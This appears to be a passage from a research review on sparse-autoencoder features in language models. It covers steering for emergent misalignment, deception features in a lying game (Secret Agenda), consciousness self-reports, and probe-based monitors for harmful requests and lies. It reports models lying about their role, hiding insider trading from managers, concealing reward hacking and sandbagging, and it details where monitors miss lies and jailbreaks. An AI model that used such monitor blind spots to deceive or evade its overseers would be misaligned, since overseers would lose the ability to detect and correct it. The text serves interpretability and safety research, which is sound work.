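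Wang and colleagues also have a plausible explanation for why the feature survived fine-tuning. Steering the original GPT-4o with the feature made the model better at predicting the wrong-advice datasets but worse at predicting almost all the correct ones. Training on wrong advice can therefore reduce the model's error by strengthening a feature that already exists. This may be only part of what happens, since *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning can also damage a model's ability to keep different characters distinct.

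### Replications in open-weight models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in four open-weight models. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on harmful advice and another on good advice from the same field, then compared the two. The comparison excludes changes that come only from training on, say, medical text.

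Most of the 200 features that increased most had nothing obvious to do with misalignment. From the features that had changed most, the researchers chose about 30 candidates per model whose labels mentioned things like jailbreaks, manipulation or sarcasm. They then steered the well-behaved models with them, again allowing at most 10% incoherent answers. In three models, they also tried 50 random features that had changed by similarly large amounts:

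| Model | Misaligned answers after harmful fine-tuning | Average from steering with chosen features | Average from steering with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23–27% | 2.2% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21–27% | 3.3% | 0.20% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17–28% | 4.6% | 0.06% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25–35% | – | – |

Features with suspicious labels produced far more misalignment than features that had merely changed a lot, and the size of a feature's change did not predict how well it steered. This is good evidence that the labels contained information about the features' effects, even though they came from activating text.

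Still, only 20% of the chosen features caused emergent misalignment. The most effective was a Gemma 3 feature for jailbreaks that ask for an "evil" or "uncensored" assistant. Steering with it made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with 35% from fine-tuning. Reading only about this feature would give a much better impression of the labels than seeing all the candidates.

Steering one Gemma 2 feature in the opposite direction reduced misalignment to about 1% in models trained on all three kinds of harmful advice. But doing the same with the features that caused the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably remove it. Vetter and colleagues suggest that a misaligned model may rely on a different feature from the one that works best for steering.

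*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tests, without an SAE, whether misalignment depends on something already in the model. Qwen2.5-14B processed the same answers twice, once with a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once with a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in activations gave a small set of directions for this contrast. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

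This supports the idea that fine-tuning uses an existing representation of character. However, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour it was being trained on, which could partly explain the lack of misalignment.

### Do other features survive fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning often seems to change how strongly a model uses its features more than which features it has. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) found that the changes from fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on mathematical reasoning were concentrated in a small share of SAE features.

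*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) applied an SAE from the original CLIP to two fine-tuned versions. The SAE explained at least 75% of the variance in their activations. One model kept most of its features but gave more weight to those useful for the new task. Both fine-tuning methods were designed to limit how much the model could change, and one penalised adding or removing SAE features, so ordinary fine-tuning might preserve less.

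Good reconstruction also doesn't show that the labels still apply. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) used SAEs from the original Gemma 3 1B to find features disrupted by four kinds of fine-tuning. It argues that any change in a feature's activation must come from the model, because the SAE stays the same. That is true, but if a "medicine" feature fires more after fine-tuning, the model may be representing medicine more often, or the same direction may now also represent something else.

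Steering the fine-tuned model can help to distinguish these. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) took an honesty direction from Llama 3.3 70B, then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice. Two ways of steering with the old direction had these effects:

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | With the old honesty direction |
|---|---|---|---|
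| Honesty score | 56.3% | 46.2% | 79.4% or 74.6% |
| Misaligned answers | 0% | 40.7% | 24.2% or 20.8% |

The paper concludes that fine-tuning did not rotate the honesty direction. The results show that the old direction still works, but they don't rule out a moderate rotation. If the honesty direction had turned by 45 degrees, steering along the old direction would still push the model along the new one at about 71% (cos 45°) of the original strength.

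Longer training could cause larger changes. Wang and colleagues expected the model's representations to stay similar because their fine-tuning was brief. They suggest that studying a model after more extensive training may require tools such as crosscoders, which learn a shared set of features from several models.

### Variety, testing and selection

The labels for these features held partly because the researchers based them on varied evidence. Templeton and colleagues would not have arrived at "code error" from the Python typo alone. They broadened or narrowed the label with each new kind of input until it fitted. However, inputs used to choose a label can't also be used to test it independently. "Toxic persona" was based on web text, chat conversations, jailbreaks and steered answers, so its success in those settings is less surprising than if the researchers had chosen a label from web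 text and then predicted how the feature would behave elsewhere.

Testing both what triggers a feature and what effect it has also helped, because it let researchers discard the features that failed, not because it made any feature more consistent. Wang and colleagues kept one in every 210,000 features, and Templeton and colleagues picked their main examples from millions.

Selecting features for their effects is reasonable when the aim is to find one that works, but it makes the successes a poor guide to labels in general. Even among the ten features OpenAI selected this way, what triggered a feature did not always match its effect. One was labelled "first person narrative" and another "misc. fiction/narration", and it would be hard to guess from those labels that raising the features makes a model malicious.

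A better estimate would come from a random sample of features with good interpretability scores. Researchers would label each feature using one kind of text, then test the unchanged label on photographs, other languages and fine-tuned models. A label would fail if the feature stayed off when the labelled thing was present, if it fired as strongly on similar things that did not fit the label, or if steering with it produced no more of the expected effect than steering with a random feature at a comparable strength. Vetter and colleagues came closest to testing effects this way. They chose features by their labels before steering with them, and about four in five did not cause the misalignment their labels suggested.

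## Deception features in a lying game and in a model's reports about itself

Two 2025 studies steered features labelled as deception in Llama 3.3 70B, using an SAE and automatic labels from the interpretability company Goodfire. In one study, turning the features up or down did not stop the model from lying in a game. In the other, turning them down made the model much more likely to call itself conscious, and the researchers argued that the same features affect its honesty in general.

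### Lying about a role in a game

In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues adapted the party game Secret Hitler. Players belong to two secret factions, and the smaller one wins immediately if its leader becomes president. The model gets an invented transcript of the first five rounds and joins in the sixth as that leader. Other players then ask which side it is on. The rules forbid lying in speeches, but nobody enforces the ban, and the model's instructions are to play ruthlessly to win.

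All 38 models lied at least once, in samples of 2 to 30 games each. Lying rates ranged from 20% for Grok 3 (2 of 10 games) to 90–100% for a group that included Llama 3.3 70B. For the steering experiments, the researchers replaced the political factions with snails and slugs. The model led the slugs, so "I am a Snail" was a lie.

They chose more than 100 features by hand, with labels about deception, lying, scheming, secret agendas and identity, and adjusted them on Goodfire's scale from −1 to +1. Turning a deception feature all the way down never made the model tell the truth. With the feature "tactical deception and misdirection methods", the model lied at both −1 and +1. The wording of the lies sometimes changed. By contrast, adjusting a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning bananas.

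DeLeeuw and colleagues report three exceptions. Turning three features down together as far as possible occasionally prevented the lie, but made the text much less coherent. Turning up a feature for "articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions that read like public apologies. Turning up a feature for "people falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts where it otherwise would not.

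The paper does not give the number of games per feature, and with only a few games, a partial effect would be easy to miss. If a feature cut lying from 95% of games to 70%, the model would still lie in three games in a row about a third of the time. The experiment is good evidence that none of these features stops lying entirely, but weak evidence that they have no effect on it.

### Did the features fire during the lies?

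DeLeeuw and colleagues also checked this in another model, Gemma 2, using the Gemma Scope SAEs. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive during most of the lies. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions fired reliably. The results were similar for some examples from an earlier study, in which a model acting as a stock trader hid its insider trading from its managers. However, an appendix describes two of the inactive features as "consistently flagged", though this may refer to the keyword search that found them.

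These are misses if the labels are meant to cover lies the model tells. But they don't show whether the features steered in Llama were active, because those features come from a different model and a different SAE.

The researchers thought unlabelled features looked more promising. They gave 149 prompts about insider trading to Llama and sorted the responses by whether the model made the trade, found the trade but did not make it, or did neither. Average SAE activations differed clearly between making the trade and refusing. But the features that differed most in the smaller Llama model had labels such as "financial trading transactions" and "trade execution code patterns", as one would expect if the activations distinguished trading from refusing to trade. The researchers did not sort the responses by whether the model lied, so this experiment provides little evidence about detecting deception.

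### Four explanations for the failed steering

The label "tactical deception" may poorly describe both what activates the feature and what it does. Researchers could write new passages about tactical deception and similar ones about honest tactics, then check whether the feature fires only on the first kind. They could also steer with it on ordinary prompts to see what it does. The feature that made the model lie in otherwise honest responses suggests that at least one of the labels has some connection to deception.

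Alternatively, the feature could be correctly labeled but fire only when the model reads about deception, not when it deceives someone. To test this, researchers could run the game twice, once with the model as a slug and once as a snail, and have it say "I am a Snail" both times. A feature that detects the model's own lies should fire more strongly when the model is a slug, because only then is the sentence a lie. If the feature fires on stories about deception but equally in both games, its trigger is too narrow to detect the model's own lies.

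Redundant features are a third possibility. Suppose the model lies whenever a + b is greater than 0.5, where a and b are two features that both equal 1 during the game. Setting a to 0 leaves a total of 1, so the model still lies unless b is also set to 0. Researchers could test for redundancy by ablating features in groups and comparing the results with ablating random groups of the same size. Ablating three features together occasionally stopped the lie, which fits this explanation, but without such a comparison, the cause could equally be the loss of coherence. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, a LessWrong post, studied a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and hide that it was doing so. If that many features distinguish hiding from confessing, changing one may have little effect, although some of the 43 could be consequences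 of the concealment rather than causes.

Finally, the intervention may have been too weak to overcome the incentive to win. Researchers could test this by gradually changing its strength and measuring the odds of "Snail" against "Slug". If the odds move steadily towards the truthful answer without reaching it, the intervention works but needs to be stronger. If they don't move, strength is probably not the problem. Researchers would also need to use ablation, because in the example above, forcing a down to −1 would stop the lie even though b is still active.

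The banana result shows that the tool was strong enough to control some topics. But *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* found that when steering pushed Llama 3.3 70B away from the user's request, its answers sometimes included a remark about the mistake partway through, then returned to the task while the steering was still on. A feature's immediate effect could therefore disappear by the end of a long speech.

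### Reports of consciousness after steering

In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) told GPT, Claude and Gemini models to "focus on any focus itself" and keep feeding their output back into their input. The prompt did not mention consciousness. When the models were then asked about direct subjective experience, they reported having some in 66% to 100% of trials. With control prompts, most of them almost never did, though Claude 4 Opus reported it in every trial that had no introductory prompt.

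To find out whether such reports were role-play, the researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B the same prompt, then steered it using six features and asked for an honest answer to the question "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?" The features had labels such as "acts of deception and dishonesty" and "the assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona". One was labeled "tactical deception and misdirection methods", so it is probably the same feature that had failed to stop the lies about snails.

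They varied each feature from −0.6 to +0.6, with ten runs at each setting. Turning any of the six down made the model say yes nearly every time, and turning it up made yes much rarer. They then changed two to four randomly chosen features together, by 0.4 to 0.6 in either direction:

| Prompt before the question | Trials per setting | "Yes" with features turned down | "Yes" with features turned up |
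|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on focus itself | 50 | 96% | 16% |
| Write a history of Rome | 20 | 0% | 0% |
| Generate ideas about consciousness | 20 | 0% | 0% |
| None | 20 | 0% | 0% |

Berg and colleagues reason that if the model's reports of having experiences were role-play, turning up role-play and deception features should have produced more of these reports, but it produced fewer. They suggest that, taken at face value, this means the model may be role-playing when it denies having experiences, though they do not claim that it is conscious.

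### The TruthfulQA test

The argument depends on the features affecting honesty, so Berg and colleagues also used them to steer the model on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. The model answered 44% of the questions truthfully with the features turned down and 20% with them turned up. It did better with them turned down in 28 of the 29 categories that could be compared. They conclude that the features could represent honesty across many subjects.

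The comparison shows that the features affect more than answers about consciousness, but the paper's text gives no score for the unsteered model. If that score were 30%, turning the features down would have made the model more truthful. If it were 44%, turning them down would not have changed the score, and if it were 60%, steering in either direction would have made the model less truthful.

A model may also answer a TruthfulQA question wrongly without lying, either because it believes a misconception or because steering has made it worse at answering questions. The language model that graded the answers could label them only "truthful" or "deceptive", with no category for mistakes. O'Brien and colleagues found that even turning up a philosophy feature could reduce accuracy, so Berg and colleagues' result needs a comparison with random features at the same strength. *Can SAE steering reveal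 sandbagging*, a LessWrong post, uses this kind of control to check whether features for deception or for noticing a test are better than random ones at restoring abilities that a model has been told to hide.

A better test of honesty would use questions that the model can answer correctly but has a reason to lie about, as the snail game does. If turning down "tactical deception" makes the model more honest in general, it should have made the model more likely to confess in the game, but DeLeeuw and colleagues saw no sign of this. The two studies do not strictly contradict each other, because Berg and colleagues' main result came from changing several features together. Testing the same combinations in the snail game, at the same strengths, would allow a direct comparison.

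### Other readings of the consciousness result

The features could control role-play without controlling honesty. Turning them up might then make the model play a different character from the one Berg and colleagues had in mind, such as the unfeeling machine of science fiction. Some of the answers fit this explanation. In one, the model calls itself "a system of code and data". But the explanation is harder to apply to one of the six features, whose label describes instructions to stay in a role by "concealing artificial nature". A model hiding that it is artificial should be more willing to call itself conscious, yet turning this feature up made it less willing. Either the label describes the feature's effect poorly, or the effect depends on the prompt.

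Another possibility is that a feature about deception simply makes the model write about deception, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature made Claude write about the bridge. With the features turned up, Llama described itself as "a machine designed to maintain the illusion of awareness" and its words as "a fabrication". An answer about one's own consciousness that brings in illusions and fabrications is likely to deny it, so the denials could be a side effect of the topic.

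The answers also differed in style, from short and immediate with the features turned down ("Yes. I am here. Now.") to longer and more technical with them turned up. *As a Language Model* (2026) reports that the formatting that marks a conversation as a chat can switch the voice in which a model talks about itself, and that steering can reproduce the switch. If the deception features affect this voice, they could change the answer without changing anything related to honesty.

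Steering might also make "yes" more likely regardless of the question. The model never said yes after the control prompts, which counts against a general bias, but a bias could be limited to similar questions. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) added concepts to models' activations and asked the models whether they noticed. Adding the concepts did little to increase "yes" answers to unrelated factual questions, but made them far more common on absurd questions that closely resembled the real one. Berg and colleagues could check for such a bias by asking, after the same prompt, whether the model is free of subjective experience. If turning the features down makes "yes" more common for both questions, the answers are not evidence of honesty.

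Researchers could also test whether the deception features change the model's statements about consciousness directly, rather than by affecting its honesty. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) used 2,472 labelled examples to find a direction that separates affirming consciousness from denying it. The test would be to remove the part of each feature's decoder vector that lies along such a direction, then repeat the steering. If the effect disappears, the feature may have been acting directly on those statements. If it remains, this explanation becomes less likely.

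Berg and colleagues anticipated the objection that turning the features down might weaken the model's training to avoid certain answers, including claims of consciousness. They tested the features on violent, toxic, sexual, political and self-harm prompts and report no systematic effect. The scores mostly stayed near the bottom of a five-point scale, but average toxicity was 1.00 with the features turned down and 2.05 with them turned up. The objection predicts the opposite, but the difference still suggests that the features affect more than honesty.

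The researchers also accept that a model might imitate human descriptions of experience without representing the imitation as role-play. In that case, turning down a role-play feature would not stop the imitation, even if the feature's label were correct.

### Why the control prompts had no effect

Adjusting the same features after the control prompts had no visible effect on the answer. Berg and colleagues treat this as evidence that the effect is specific to self-reference. But it also weakens their suggestion that denials are role-play, which they support by pointing out that models deny experience in nearly identical scripted words after control prompts. If those denials were role-play controlled by these features, turning the features down should have changed the denials too. They could answer that the model has experiences to report only after the self-referential prompt, but then the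 scripted denials elsewhere would be honest and could not support the suggestion.

The four explanations for the failure in the snail game apply here as well:

| Explanation | What would be happening after a control prompt | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | The features control something like style, which changes the answer only after the self-referential prompt | Steer on lies about facts the model knows, and on reversed versions of the question |
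| Narrow trigger | The features represent deception but are active only after the self-referential prompt | Record their activations after all four prompts |
| Redundant features | Other features keep the denial in place | Ablate larger groups and compare them with random groups |
| Too weak | Steering makes "yes" more likely, but it remains very rare | Measure the probability of "yes" directly |

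Turning the features down could have the same effect after a control prompt and still produce no "yes" in 20 trials. After the self-referential prompt, the odds of "yes" were 24 to 1 with the features turned down and about 1 to 5 with them turned up, a ratio of 126. If turning them down and turning them up each changed the odds by the same factor, turning them down multiplied the odds by about 11. Suppose the unsteered model says "yes" once in 3,000 trials after a control prompt. Multiplying those odds by 11 would raise the rate to about 11 in 3,000, and a set of 20 trials would still contain no "yes" about 93% of the time.

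The features' activations would also help interpret the main result. Berg and colleagues describe steering as adding a scaled version of the feature, so a negative value could change the model even when the feature is off. If the deception features were already off, turning them down pushed the model's activations in the opposite direction without removing any deception. That direction may have a quite different meaning or none.

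### Checking the denials with truth classifiers

Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models*, tested whether models believe their own denials. They asked seven models from the Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS families about 50 questions such as "Is it true that you have subjective experiences?", along with negated versions. They used classifiers trained on the models' activations to predict whether the true answer was yes or no.

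The researchers trained the classifiers on questions with known answers, including copies in which the model was told always to say yes or always to say no, so that the classifiers would have to detect more than what the model was about to write. The best kind of classifier was almost perfectly accurate on similar new questions, and the others reached about 90%. When asked about consciousness, the models denied being sentient, and the classifiers gave no clear evidence that the denials were untruthful.

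Kaiser and Enderby say this contrasts with Berg and colleagues' findings, but they did not use the self-referential prompt or steer any features. Llama also denied being conscious in Berg and colleagues' control conditions. The classifiers also have a labelling problem, because they learned "true" from questions like whether humans can bruise, and this may not carry over to questions about a model's experience. Classifiers trained on facts about cities and animals gave similar results, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it. Kaiser and Enderby suggest combining the two approaches. One way would be to run the classifiers while steering the deception features and check whether the predicted truth changes along with the answer.

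### Features for honest and deceptive instructions

Neither steering study measured how its features responded when Llama 3.3 70B switched from telling the truth to lying. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, made a similar measurement in two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They asked the models whether statements were true or false. In one prompt they told the model to be honest and answer correctly, in another they told it to be dishonest and answer incorrectly, and in a third they gave neither instruction. They recorded SAE activations just before the model answered.

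Compared with the neutral prompt, the deceptive prompt changed the activations much more than the honest one did. In Llama, the difference peaked around layer 16. The researchers picked the two features in each layer whose average activation differed most between honest and deceptive prompts. One of the features chosen in layer 16 was active almost only with the honest prompt, while one chosen in layer 32 was active mainly with the deceptive prompt.

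These are two different features, although Long and colleagues describe the result as features flipping their activation pattern. Each layer has its own SAE, and the researchers chose the features separately in each. "Second most sensitive feature" is a rank, which different features hold in different layers, so the result is not evidence that a feature changes its meaning between layers 16 and 32. To test for that, researchers would first have to match features across layers, for example with a crosscoder trained on both. These features are also unrelated to the Goodfire ones, which come from a different model.

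The researchers call these features "deception-associated", but they might instead respond to words such as "dishonest" and "incorrectly", or to the instruction itself, regardless of the model's answer. One way to check is to look at the statements Llama answered correctly with both the honest and the deceptive prompt. On number comparisons, it was right 92% of the time with the honest prompt and 31% with the deceptive one, so it must have answered at least 23% of the statements correctly both times. If, with the deceptive prompt, the "deceptive" feature fires as strongly on these statements as on those Llama answered falsely, it is tracking the instruction.

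Redundancy is also likely, since the deceptive prompt changed many features and the top two are only the most visible. Ablating those two, then larger groups, would show how many the model needs in order to lie. Long and colleagues did not intervene on any features, so the concern about too weak an intervention does not apply to their study, but they also could not show that the features help cause the false answers.

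Even a correct label might cover only lies that a model has been told to tell. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) tested a similar possibility with directions computed from activations, without an SAE. Some came from instructed lies and others from lies that the model told without being asked. The experiment subtracted each direction from the activations in layers 19 to 32 on prompts that tend to produce spontaneous lies, and a judge scored the answers for deception. These are the scores for deception by omission, which averaged 49.7 without steering:

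| Direction subtracted | Strength 0.5 | Strength 1 | Strength 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies, taken from the prompt | 25.6 | 17.4 | 14.2 |
| Instructed lies, taken from the response | 31.8 | 26.3 | 61.1 |
| Spontaneous lies, taken from the prompt | 25.8 | 14.0 | 23.3 |
| Spontaneous lies, taken from the response | 37.4 | 55.2 | 75.4 |

The directions from instructed lies also worked on spontaneous ones, at least at low strengths, so a direction taken from a narrow context can still have an effect outside it. Subtracting the direction taken from spontaneous lying responses reduced deception at strength 0.5 but increased it at 1.5, where the answers were also much less coherent. Testing only the strongest setting would have suggested that the direction had the opposite effect from its label.

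## Monitors for harmful requests and lying on unfamiliar inputs

Features that don't control a model's lies might still help detect them, because a monitor depends on what makes a feature fire, not on the feature's effect. But a monitor runs on whatever users send, including inputs quite unlike those used to label the feature. On such inputs, SAE features have been worse at detecting harmful requests than simple probes on the model's raw activations, and both methods have often failed to detect lies.

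### From a label to an alert

To build a monitor, a developer first decides what to measure. One option is to search the labels for a feature such as "requests for weapons instructions" and use its activation as the score. Another is to collect harmful and harmless requests and train a linear probe, which gives an activation vector x the score

s = w · x + b

Training sets the weights w and the offset b so that harmful requests score higher. A sparse SAE probe is a mixture of the two. It uses the activations of k features from the dictionary and learns a weight for each:

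s = w₁z₁ + … + w_k z_k + b

A request has many tokens, so the developer also has to decide which score to use, such as the score at the last token or the highest score at any token. The developer then sets a threshold for flagging requests. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but raises more false alarms.

Finally, the developer decides what an alert does. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes alerts that trigger automated safeguards or human review. Automatic blocking is fast, but every false alarm then affects a harmless user. Human reviewers can correct false alarms, but they can only read a limited number of alerts.

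Harmful requests are rare, so false alarms can easily outnumber correct ones, as they did for the "medical emergency" feature in general chat. If p is the share of requests that are harmful, d the share of those that the monitor detects, and f the share of harmless requests that set it off, then

share of alerts that are right = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, so a million requests include 100 harmful ones. In testing, the monitor detected 90% of harmful requests and gave false alarms on 0.1% of harmless ones. Then users start writing differently:

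| | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | False alarms | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in testing | 90 | 10 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Detection falls to 50% | 50 | 50 | 1,000 | 5% |
| False alarms rise to 0.5% | 90 | 10 | 5,000 | 2% |
| Both | 50 | 50 | 5,000 | 1% |

The extra false alarms cause most of the decline in the quality of the alerts, and reviewers would soon notice them. The 40 extra misses are probably worse, but reviewers wouldn't see them because a miss produces no alert.

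A monitor that is right in only 1% of its alerts could be acceptable if a second check takes little compute. Suppose another model screens each alert and passes on 90% of the real ones and 1% of the false ones. Reviewers would get 45 harmful requests and 50 harmless ones, so almost half of what they read would be harmful. The second check would not catch the 50 harmful requests that never set off an alert.

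### Harmful requests in new jailbreaks

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAE features would make better monitors on unfamiliar inputs. They thought the features might, because a linear probe can use any pattern that separates the training examples, including accidental ones. A probe restricted to a few features, each standing for a real concept, should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

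The researchers measured activations at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The task was to detect whether the user wanted something harmful. A harmful request inside a jailbreak still counted as harmful, even if the jailbreak worked. A harmful request counted as harmless if the researchers had changed the instructions so that the model only had to do something innocent with the text, such as count its words.

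| | Training data and familiar test data | Shifted test data |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful) and Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), a set of prompts that look toxic and that models often refuse by mistake, and internal chat data |
| Jailbreaks | A prompt called AIM, two role-plays, and a string of characters optimised to defeat refusals | A prompt called "evil confidant" and one by a jailbreaker known as Pliny |
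| Innocent uses of harmful text | Count the words; ignore this item in a list of instructions | Repeat the text in capitals; list synonyms for its key words |

The researchers used 4,046 training examples, 1,014 familiar test examples and 3,850 shifted test examples. Where jailbreaks varied in strength, they put the weaker ones in the training data to make the shifted test harder.

The linear probe on raw activations had an AUROC, the probability that a harmful request scores higher than a harmless one, of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on shifted data. Single SAE features did much worse and could not properly separate the training examples. Probes with about 20 features were nearly perfect on familiar data but noticeably worse on shifted data, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

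Gemma Scope's SAEs were not trained on the model's own chat replies, which could have put them at a disadvantage. When Smith and colleagues trained them further on chat data, the SAE probes improved, but this closed only about half the gap. In some cases, the best single feature from these SAEs came close to the linear probe on shifted data. But the researchers used labelled examples to find that feature, and a developer who picked one by reading feature labels would probably do worse.

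Some of the gap comes from information the SAE leaves out. Smith and colleagues compared linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations with probes trained on the activations themselves. With the original SAE, using the reconstruction lowered performance by only 0.0018 on familiar data but by 0.048 on shifted data. The missing information hardly mattered until the inputs changed, so a developer who checked the reconstruction only on familiar requests would have missed the problem.

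The features also helped expose a flaw in the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, while the harmful requests were all instructions. A detector built on this feature would have scored well in testing but failed on harmful questions. The researchers noticed because they could see what the feature fired on, and they cleaned up this and other accidental differences before training the final probes. The linear probe also benefited from the cleaning, which makes the comparison a little unfair to SAEs.

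The linear probe's AUROC of 0.999 is consistent with it being either a poor monitor or a good one. Suppose one harmless request in a thousand scores higher than every harmful request, and the other harmless ones all score lower. The AUROC is 0.999, but any threshold low enough to catch a harmful request also flags those high-scoring harmless ones. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, at most 9% of alerts would be right. The AUROC would also be 0.999 if one harmful request in a thousand scored lower than every harmless one and the rest scored higher, but the monitor could then catch 99.9% of harmful requests with no false alarms.

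A test set of this size is too small to show which of these a developer should expect. Even if all 3,850 shifted examples had been harmless and none had caused a false alarm, the actual false-alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.08%. At that rate, only about one in ten alerts from a monitor that detected 90% of harmful requests would be correct.

### Why SAE probes transferred less well

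Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few concepts, since what counts as harmful depends partly on the judgement of whoever wrote the dataset. A linear probe can add up hundreds of weak clues, while a sparse probe is limited to a handful. The SAE could therefore be working properly and still be the wrong tool for detecting harmful intent.

The SAE could also lack the features a monitor needs. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four types of SAE on artificial data where the true features were known. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. A sparse probe on such a dictionary would have to approximate the missing concepts with the features it does contain. A feature can also fail to fire on some inputs it should cover, as the first-letter features did when more specific features absorbed some of their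 words.

A dictionary can also represent accidental patterns as clearly as real ones. The question-mark feature was probably a good feature, and a probe restricted to a few features can still rely on it. Smith and colleagues suspect that several of these explanations are partly true, and they are no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar inputs.

The result also holds beyond harmful requests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels et al. (2025) looked for conditions in which SAE probes would have an advantage: few training examples, very unequal numbers of positive and negative examples, wrong labels in the training data, and distribution shift. SAE probes won on some individual datasets, but ensembles that included them did not consistently beat ensembles of other methods alone. The researchers' blog post, *Takeaways From Our Recent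 Work on SAE Probing*, describes how SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the team found a stronger method to compare them with.

The most encouraging result for SAEs comes from a study of biology-related misuse, in which Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found that SAE probes had a slight advantage. They took each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt before training the classifier, which helps when the evidence is scattered. According to Smith and colleagues, Kantamneni and Engels found that this method can beat a probe on a single token but does not systematically beat a probe with an attention mechanism, which learns which tokens to look at. So the advantage may come from combining evidence across tokens and have little to do with the features. Smith and colleagues gained little from the same method, perhaps because Gemma already gathers information about harmful content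 at the marker that ends the user's turn.

All these comparisons assume that the developer has labelled examples to train on. Feature descriptions are more attractive when there are none, as with a new kind of misuse. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested this with individual neurons in open-weight models. They chose neurons using top-activating passages, automatic descriptions and contributions to the output, with no further training. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than trained classifiers. A monitor built from feature descriptions could therefore be a reasonable stopgap while a developer collects examples.

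### Lies of an unfamiliar kind

Lies are harder to label than harmful requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions, and probably harder to detect, because whether an answer is a lie depends on what the model believes. In 2025, Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench, a collection of lies told by open-weight models for different reasons. They found that lie detectors often fail on kinds of lies they weren't trained on.

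Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, extended this work by comparing SAE features with raw ("dense") activations. They trained probes on 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a dataset with three kinds of lie (fabrication, omission and exaggeration), then tested them on four parts of Liars' Bench. The table gives the results for a standard linear probe on layer 31 of Gemma 2 27B and for the same kind of probe on an SAE with 131,072 features. "Lies caught" uses the probe's default threshold.

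| Test set | What the model lies about | AUROC, dense | AUROC, SAE | Lies caught, dense | Lies caught, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | Itself, such as whether it is human, after an instruction to convince the user | 0.67 | 0.67 | 93% | 86% |
| Gender secret | Whether it knows the user's gender, which it learned in fine-tuning to keep secret | 0.51 | 0.46 | 22% | 11% |
| Harm pressure, choice | The answer to a multiple-choice question asked for a harmful purpose | 0.48 | 0.48 | 32% | 29% |
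| Harm pressure, knowledge | Whether it knows how to do something dangerous | 0.35 | 0.31 | 32% | 13% |

Neither probe was noticeably better than guessing (an AUROC of 0.5) outside the convincing game. Even in that game, the 93% is misleading, because a probe that catches 93% of lies with an AUROC of only 0.67 must also flag more than a quarter of honest answers.

SAE features therefore did not solve the problem of transfer. They did about as well as dense activations or slightly worse, and caught fewer lies in every row. Results for other types of probe were more mixed. One that uses pairs of features caught 36% of the lies about dangerous knowledge with SAE features and 20% with dense activations, but its AUROC was lower with SAE features (0.48 against 0.54). Moustafa and colleagues did no significance tests, so small differences may be noise. Their probes also had access to the SAE's whole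 dictionary, while a monitor that used one feature labelled "deception" would have much less information.

To check whether Gemma's activations contain any sign of these lies, the researchers trained new probes on half of each test set and tested them on the other half. With dense activations, the AUROC rose to between 0.77 and 0.92 on three of the sets, so much of the failure on those sets comes from transfer. It reached only 0.61 on the multiple-choice questions, where the activations may contain little sign of lying. The new probes also had the advantage of measuring activations after a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive.

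Some probes trained to detect lies usually scored honest answers higher than lies. In Mistral Small 3.1 24B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.14 on lies about dangerous knowledge at an early layer and 0.13 at a later one, so an honest answer scored as more deceptive than a lie about 86% of the time. At the default threshold, the probe caught 1% or fewer of these lies. Reversing its scores would make it a fairly good detector, but a developer would need labelled lies of this kind to know to reverse them.

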